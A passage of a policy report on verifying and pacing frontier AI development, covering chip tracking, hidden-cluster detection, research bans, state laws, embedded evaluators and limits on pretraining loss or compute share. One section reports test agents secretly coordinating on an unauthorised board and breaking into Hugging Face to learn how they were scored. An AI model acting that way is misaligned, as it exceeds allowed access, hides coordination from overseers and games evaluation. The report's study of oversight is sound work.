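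Lamberth and Scharre count the biological weapons ban among the successes, although the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale. That makes sense if success means armies do not use the weapon. That standard is too lenient for AI if a dangerous system could cause a disaster while its developer is still testing it.

### Stopping, slowing and keeping small

| Control | Did it stop the work? | Did it slow the work? | Did it keep the work small? |
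|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on recombinant DNA | Yes, for months, among open scientists | Briefly | No, and nobody intended it to |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Not in the Soviet Union | Unclear | No, Biopreparat had dozens of facilities |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | In most countries | Probably | Largely, since even Syria gave up most of its known stock |
| Ordinary policing of Aum Shinrikyo | No | Yes, by more than a year | Yes, about a dozen insiders carried out the attacks |
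| Encryption export controls | No | Yes, for products sold abroad | No |

Delaying the spread of a technology helps only if somebody uses the time. American officials hoped that export controls would delay the spread of strong encryption while they promoted *key escrow*, a system in which the government or another trusted body would keep copies of people's encryption keys. In 1993 they proposed the Clipper Chip, a telephone chip that used key escrow, but the public resisted it and a researcher found a flaw in it the next year. The government later gave up on key escrow, so the delay had little lasting benefit.

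Limiting the scale of secret work is more promising for AI, as long as the most dangerous systems need thousands of chips. A private group hiding from chip suppliers, cloud companies and the police will struggle to assemble that many. This protection will weaken as training gets cheaper, and it does little to stop a government.

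## Could a secret AI project be detected?

The chance of finding a secret AI project depends on its size and who runs it. Scher, who analysed how governments could verify restrictions on AI research, considers three kinds of violator: a covert state project, an established AI company, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources.

A covert state project is the hardest to deal with. It has money, professional security and friendly local police, and other governments may not know that it exists. But to match the most advanced AI systems, it still needs thousands of chips, a large power supply, and people to build and run its data centres. Foreign intelligence agencies, defectors and records of chip sales are most likely to reveal it.

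An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is easier to monitor because its location is known, but forbidden work there is hard to tell from the permitted work beside it. The company produces code, experiment logs and computing bills, which inspectors can compare with how its chips have been used. It also employs many people who would rather not break the law. Some proposals would station evaluators inside the company.

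Rogue academics leave the fewest physical traces, since their equipment may fit in one room. However, Scher notes that people who defy the rules for ideological reasons might publish their results or organise events. The IAEA already reads scientific papers as part of its nuclear safeguards, and monitors of AI research could do the same. But somebody who bought a few chips and kept quiet would probably escape notice.

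### From the factory to the data centre

Most plans for monitoring AI start with chips, because very few companies can make the advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the central part of every leading AI chip, though he called this speculative.

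Inspectors could count AI chips as they left the factory, and a registry could then record each chip's owner and location until it was destroyed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require governments to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and to update their registers every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could check random samples of chips instead of every one.

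Tracking chips from the factory does not help with the millions that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house just 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large ones.

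Monitors can find more buildings by looking for electricity use and heat. Scher said in his talk that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders can follow such sites closely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* concludes from a September 2025 satellite image that two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, were probably fully operational.

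Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre when seen from above. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat but fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Small commercial buildings rarely have cooling towers, so a row of tall ones beside a building that size stands out. They also cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones.

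Somebody still has to go inside a suspicious building to confirm what it is. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start physical inspections immediately if they let each other in. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Chips could one day report their own locations by timing messages to servers around the world, which would make these visits unnecessary. But an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

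### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders could detect most facilities that nobody is trying to hide, down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents. But they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Their rough upper limit is about a million chips, the number they expect would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A single hidden cluster of that size is very unlikely, because it would need all the missing chips in the world and nearly as much power as Colossus 2.

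Scher and colleagues reach similar conclusions. They think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The table lists these judgements with the time each cluster would need for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train.

| H100 equivalents | Power | Could monitors find it? | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
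|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very likely, though a state might hide one | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably, unless the owner hides it well | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Uncertain | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Unlikely | 80 years |
| 8 | 0.01 MW | No reliable method | 1,000 years |

Clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips are the main worry today, because they are large enough to train a frontier model within a year and a capable government might be able to hide one. A small private group would need many years to train such a model on a cluster small enough to escape notice. Monitoring could therefore keep hobbyists from training frontier models for now, but it could not fully reassure rival governments about each other.

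As training requires less compute, clusters of about 1,000 H100s will become large enough to matter, and monitors may not be able to find them. The detection limit of 10,000 H100s is uncertain because it is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters.

Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites, which weakens any method that looks for one large building. Scher and Thiergart give this as a reason to track chips rather than hunt for data centres, and warn that governments may have to monitor even fairly small facilities. Baker and colleagues think decentralised training weakens chip tracking and whistleblower programmes less, presumably because the project still needs chips and staff. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the drafters of the agreement limited connection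 speeds to stop people from linking unmonitored clusters to train a dangerous model.

### What are the declared chips doing?

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what its chips are computing. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Each layer, if fully built, could check compliance by itself, so a violator would have to get past all six.

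| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs development, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Devices measure power use and other signs of activity | Needs development |
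| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

Suppose a company declares a training run that complies with the rules. Inspectors could pick random segments of the run, repeat them on chips that both sides trust, and check whether the results roughly match. This tests whether the declared run took place. Because the company might also have run something it didn't declare, the inspectors would use power measurements to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, too little is left over for a large secret run.

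The estimate has to be very accurate at the largest sites. An error of 5 percent at a data centre with a million H100s leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit rules that can tolerate a small undeclared share.

Records kept by the chips would be more precise, but the company being inspected has physical control of the chips, which were not designed to resist a government. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart favour putting a separate secure processor beside each chip to check its work. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

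Inspectors also need a way to test a company's model without being able to steal it. Some AI chips already offer *Confidential Computing*, which lets two parties agree on a program and run it on private data that neither can see in full. The inspectors get the test result but not the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. These were willing partners. Checking a hostile state would be much harder, because it might try to break the chip's security.

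AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could already verify a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies and read their logs, and chipmakers could hand over their sales records. Governments could also use satellite images and electricity data to look for hidden sites. This is a good answer to people who say verification needs new inventions, but it is less convincing on secret state projects, because sales records and satellites cannot rule out a well-hidden cluster of 10,000 chips.

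Better checks on declared chips do not solve that problem. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as reliable as its weakest part, since a sensible violator will attack that part. A government that can build a secret data centre has little reason to cheat at a site that inspectors visit.

### Restricting research as well as chips

Because better methods weaken any limit on chips, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research too. Their draft agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China and might last for decades, until people knew how to build superintelligence safely.

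| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility, within 120 days |
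| Research towards superintelligence, or that would undermine verification | Banned |

These limits are strict. The ban on training starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and because they wanted to leave some room for better methods.

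The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the chip limit by accident. On optimistic assumptions about their speed, these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models but would find a banned run impractical.

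However, if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in about two and a half years, or about four years at the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use. A legal cluster of 16 chips could then train a model as capable as today's frontier models. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They present the research ban as less intrusive.

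In his later paper, Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such a ban, and groups them by target:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, monitoring of requests to AI models |
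| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Protection of model parameters and research secrets |

Several ways to detect a secret AI project have close precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear power plants have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978. Governments could introduce whistleblower rewards and interviews quickly, but most checks on chip use need further research. Some measures, such as leaders publicly ordering people not to join secret projects, would only support verification.

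Scher considers clusters of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. Barnett found that about half of the pretraining innovations in his sample needed no more hardware than that. Governments therefore could not stop every small experiment.

Inspectors at large data centres could make secret results harder to use by checking each training run for methods that nobody had used before the ban. Somebody who discovered a better method on eight hidden chips could not apply it on a monitored cluster without exposing it. This is one of Scher's best ideas, because large-scale testing is the part of research that small groups are least able to do. It fails if the researcher works for a government with a large secret data centre, a case Scher calls the most difficult challenge. If AI systems learn to do research without human experts,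 a covert project may need only such a data centre.

A ban would also deter people who could avoid detection. Most companies and scientists obey the law, investors avoid illegal businesses, and a researcher who cannot publish loses much of the reward for discovery. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

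Even at the top of that range, progress would be much slower. In the formula Tadepalli uses, cutting labour and experiment compute to a tenth cuts the rate of progress to a tenth. The hundredfold fall in training costs that now takes two and a half years would then take about 26 years, and at 1 percent of the effort it would take more than 250. These figures assume that the remaining researchers are typical, which is doubtful. A state project might keep the most talented people and the most chips, and one unexpected discovery could make up for decades of slow work. Still, the figures show why a ban could be worth having even if some people broke it.

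### Could everyone keep the secret?

Because whistleblowers and informants do so much of the work in these plans, it matters how many people a project needs. Suppose each member has the same yearly chance p of exposing it, and that one person's decision does not affect another's. With n members working for t years, the chance that at least one exposes it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If p is 1 percent, a project with 200 people has a 98 percent chance of exposure within two years. A project with five people has about a 10 percent chance. The 1 percent is only an example, and the answer changes a good deal with it:

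| Members | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 200 | 33% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Frontier developers have needed large teams. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a secret project, such as construction workers and suppliers. But a project that copied known methods might need fewer people than the original developer, and AI agents are reducing the number of engineers a given task requires.

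The calculation assumes that members decide independently whether to talk, which is unlikely because they work for the same employer, fear the same police and may believe in the same cause. Suppose that in half of all secret projects, members are so loyal or frightened that nobody would ever talk, while in the other half each member has a 2 percent yearly chance of talking. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of exposing a 200-person project over two years falls from 98 percent to 50 percent, because having more members doesn't make exposure more likely in a project where nobody will talk.

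The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to be less optimistic about detecting a secret AI project. If each of the 30 or so people who knew the real purpose of one virus institute had had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it each year, the chance of exposure within ten years would have been 95 percent. Yet the full scale of the programme stayed secret until Pasechnik defected in 1989. Either the chance per person was far below 1 percent, or the pressures of Soviet life kept nearly everyone silent together.

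Exposure must also come in time. If a 200-person project needs only six months, and each member has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure falls to 63 percent, even if members decide independently. Foreign governments then have to believe the informant and act before somebody copies the finished model. Clear reporting channels and offers of asylum, including for a whistleblower's family, could raise the chance that people speak up early. These measures would help least in a small group of committed friends.

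### Surveillance and freedom of inquiry

Scher's list of tools that could expose a secret project includes software that monitors employees' computers, polygraph tests, sting operations and automated reading of what people ask AI models to do. He warns that officials could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing them because they would be easy to abuse.

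A research ban would intrude on people far more than chip controls would. A registry of clusters larger than 16 H100s mostly affects companies, while a research ban affects individuals and their ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so the authorities would not need to watch everybody. But those people would face questions about their work and possibly prison for doing it. The rule would also be hard to define, since the same mathematics might improve both a medical model and a general one. Scientists who could not tell what was banned might avoid useful work, whether or not the ban covered it.

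Scher and colleagues reply that they dislike restricting research and want the ban to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars. They note that governments already restrict the publication of some nuclear research. They argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. International control and narrow legal powers could reduce the risk that the agreement itself becomes oppressive.

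That reply depends on believing that superintelligence may arrive soon. Somebody who thinks it is a century away would see little justification for a large surveillance system. Even those who expect it soon should want the surveillance powers to expire unless legislators renew them, because agencies created for emergencies are seldom closed voluntarily. Tracking large clusters is much easier to justify, since it needs less surveillance of individuals and would also help with less extreme dangers, such as terrorists renting compute.

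### When better inspection creates distrust

Governments may also refuse inspections because of what the inspectors could learn. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that a stronger monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach. A single computing cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also discover how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and where its weak points are. A rival with better AI tools could extract even more from the same records years later.

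A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see. The other side then has less evidence of compliance, and opponents of the agreement there point to the gap and demand more access. That makes the first government more afraid of spying. Daley argues that better sensors cannot break this cycle because they also reveal more secrets.

Nuclear testing offers a precedent. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but no measurement could show how many inspections were enough. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

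Data centres may also be military targets. Iranian state media said Iran's forces had attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A list of every large cluster would help an enemy plan such strikes. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. Most of the largest data centres are already public knowledge, so the list would mainly reveal the smaller and more secret ones.

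AI Frontiers argues that AI companies would lose less secrecy to inspection than it seems, because states can already steal their secrets through hackers, bribed employees and compromised equipment. This may be true of training methods, but the argument is weaker for military work in the same buildings, which governments protect more carefully. Few officials would give a rival access just because it might have broken in anyway.

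Daley suggests designing monitoring so that the inspected country can check exactly what information leaves the building. Confidential Computing and the other tools that Baker and colleagues describe are attempts to do this. Joint tests could also establish what the equipment detects and what it leaks before negotiators commit to positions. Scientists spent two decades on such tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI is moving too fast to allow that much time.

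Governments could use human inspectors with broad access now, but the inspectors would see a great deal. Monitoring devices that would reveal much less still need years of work, so states that might want an agreement in 2028 would have to start paying for them well before deciding to sign one.

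## Can research inside AI companies be checked and slowed?

The leading AI companies are easy to locate, but outsiders see little of their research, and some of the danger arises before a company releases anything. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

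The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called it a warning for the whole industry. He said that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, which he runs. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, misaligned to a similar degree, could take over the internet. That is a guess about future models, but the agents in this case did their damage during a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late to prevent it.

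### What governments can already do

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

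Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. You's estimate of Anthropic's spending implies that the company spends $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes, so bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine.

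Officials receive incident reports after something has gone wrong. An audit might find a weakness earlier, but a yearly one could miss several generations of models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", though they had seemed to be all that was possible.

The federal government has acted more forcefully. After the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all its customers until 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing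 System* (2026) argues that the government now has one in practice.

These powers mostly concern who gets to use a finished model. A company that cannot sell a model abroad can still use it to build the next one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, deals more directly with what happens inside them. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, so their value as a check depends largely on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

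### Amodei's plan for pacing

*Pacing* means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, while developers continue to train new models. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because 2023 models could not act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. He also worries that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

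His September plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
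3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and that Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay. The other two steps depend on the first, because companies and governments will not keep to a limit if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing so.

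*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three would let outsiders see more of what companies do, while the last two would slow companies down, which no American law yet requires.

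Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Such liability would give companies a reason to take precautions that legislators had not thought of, but lawsuits offer little protection against a disaster whose damages no company could pay.

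Companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay at Anthropic. Companies can easily abandon such delays when a competitor gets ahead.

### What evaluators have learned from inside

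METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the best test so far of embedded access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

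METR's access showed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. The company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

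METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have checked this themselves.

They also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

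Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good. If METR had published a better training method, other developers could have used it, and AI capabilities would have advanced faster. But the same right to redact would let a company hide something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts might have read it differently.

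Evaluators could check one another's work without publishing any secrets. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It has also begun to publish measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates its compute. A government agency with security-cleared staff could also examine the redacted evidence and would be harder for a company to dismiss.

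Other reviews suggest that evaluators will criticise companies that give them access. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey about model use whose size and wording made it weak evidence. Redactions are also not always so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

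### Limiting pretraining loss

Evaluators can enforce a speed limit only if they can measure speed. A limit on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist suggests measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to every token (word fragment) that could come next. Its *loss* is:

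L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the passage, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. *Perplexity* is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

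OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know what they will be. Falling from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.69 would take more than eight years at the old rate and about 14 months at the new one.

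The apparent acceleration may be somewhat misleading. OpenAI admits that its test data is limited, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts that it is.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning that models write down. Better methods lower loss whether people or AI systems invented them, so a limit on loss would not go out of date as a compute threshold does.

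Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, summarises. His first is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The capability scores here are from Anthropic's index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
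| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss, which measures error in predicting text, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that a company can change its measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Outsiders can't directly compare even honest companies' figures. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −100 for each. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses are 1.0 and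 0.8. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to use the same test passages.

His last objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, so it can teach the model to exploit the scoring. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further warning from Anthropic that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

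Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see similar problems but still support a limit. In their extreme example of gaming, a capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one. Auditors would notice that, but they might have trouble deciding whether a subtler change was an honest research choice. They also worry about an *overhang*, a store of better methods that companies discover but do not yet use. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Anyone who stole those methods could also use them immediately.

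Pachocki himself acknowledged that loss misses advances made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues answer that this makes a limit on loss incomplete, rather than harmful. That seems right as long as companies do not treat the limit as a substitute for other rules. But Larsen and colleagues also think that further training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss would miss the most important step. According to oaoage, Anthropic would rather combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

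### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, instead of measuring the results. A company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, checking for misuse and improving capabilities. It would publish the total for each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the totals.

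In one example, a company with no pacing spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research, including work for customers that it later uses in training. In another, pacing cuts that share to 20 percent, and 51 percent of compute goes to customers. A company could therefore slow its research while selling more AI, which makes this kind of limit easier to accept than one that leaves chips idle.

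Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Cutting the share of compute for capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent leaves 30 percent as much compute for that research. If research labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 58 percent of its former rate. But AI agents do part of the work, and the compute used to run them for capabilities research counts towards the limit. If labour fell in the same proportion as compute, progress would fall to 30 percent of its former rate.

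A limit on only the share of compute would not constrain a growing company for long. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If its compute grew that fast, 20 percent of the total after about ten months would be as much compute as 66 percent was at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the absolute amount.

The auditors would also need to know which jobs count as capabilities research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that this would discourage safety work. They propose a narrower definition that leans towards counting doubtful cases, though they are willing to leave out work that needs little compute. Barnett's figures suggest that this would leave out some important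 ideas, but a company would still need a lot of compute to test them at scale.

Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. A company under pressure could label capabilities research as something else or do it on chips outside the audit. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company limited to 20 percent for capabilities research might report 20 percent but use 26 percent, which is 30 percent more than it was allowed.

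In one of their checks, the company would describe about 30 of its other projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10 percent of the compute in that category was really going to capabilities research, the chance that at least one disguised project would be among the 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If only 2 percent was, the chance falls to 45 percent. Both figures assume that the auditor would recognise a disguised project from its description. Repeating the check every two weeks would help if each draw could turn up new projects.

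| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How well the model predicts text before further training | Gains from reinforcement learning, and discoveries that the company has not yet used |
| Share of compute | How much computing power goes to improving capabilities | Growth in total compute, cheap but important ideas, and mislabelled work |

The two measures miss different things, so a company would find it harder to cheat on both. If it reported using a small share of its compute for capabilities research but its models kept improving quickly, auditors would know to investigate. Both slowdowns could end abruptly, though. For example, a company that had moved its chips from research to serving customers could move them back.

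### Who benefits from a slowdown?

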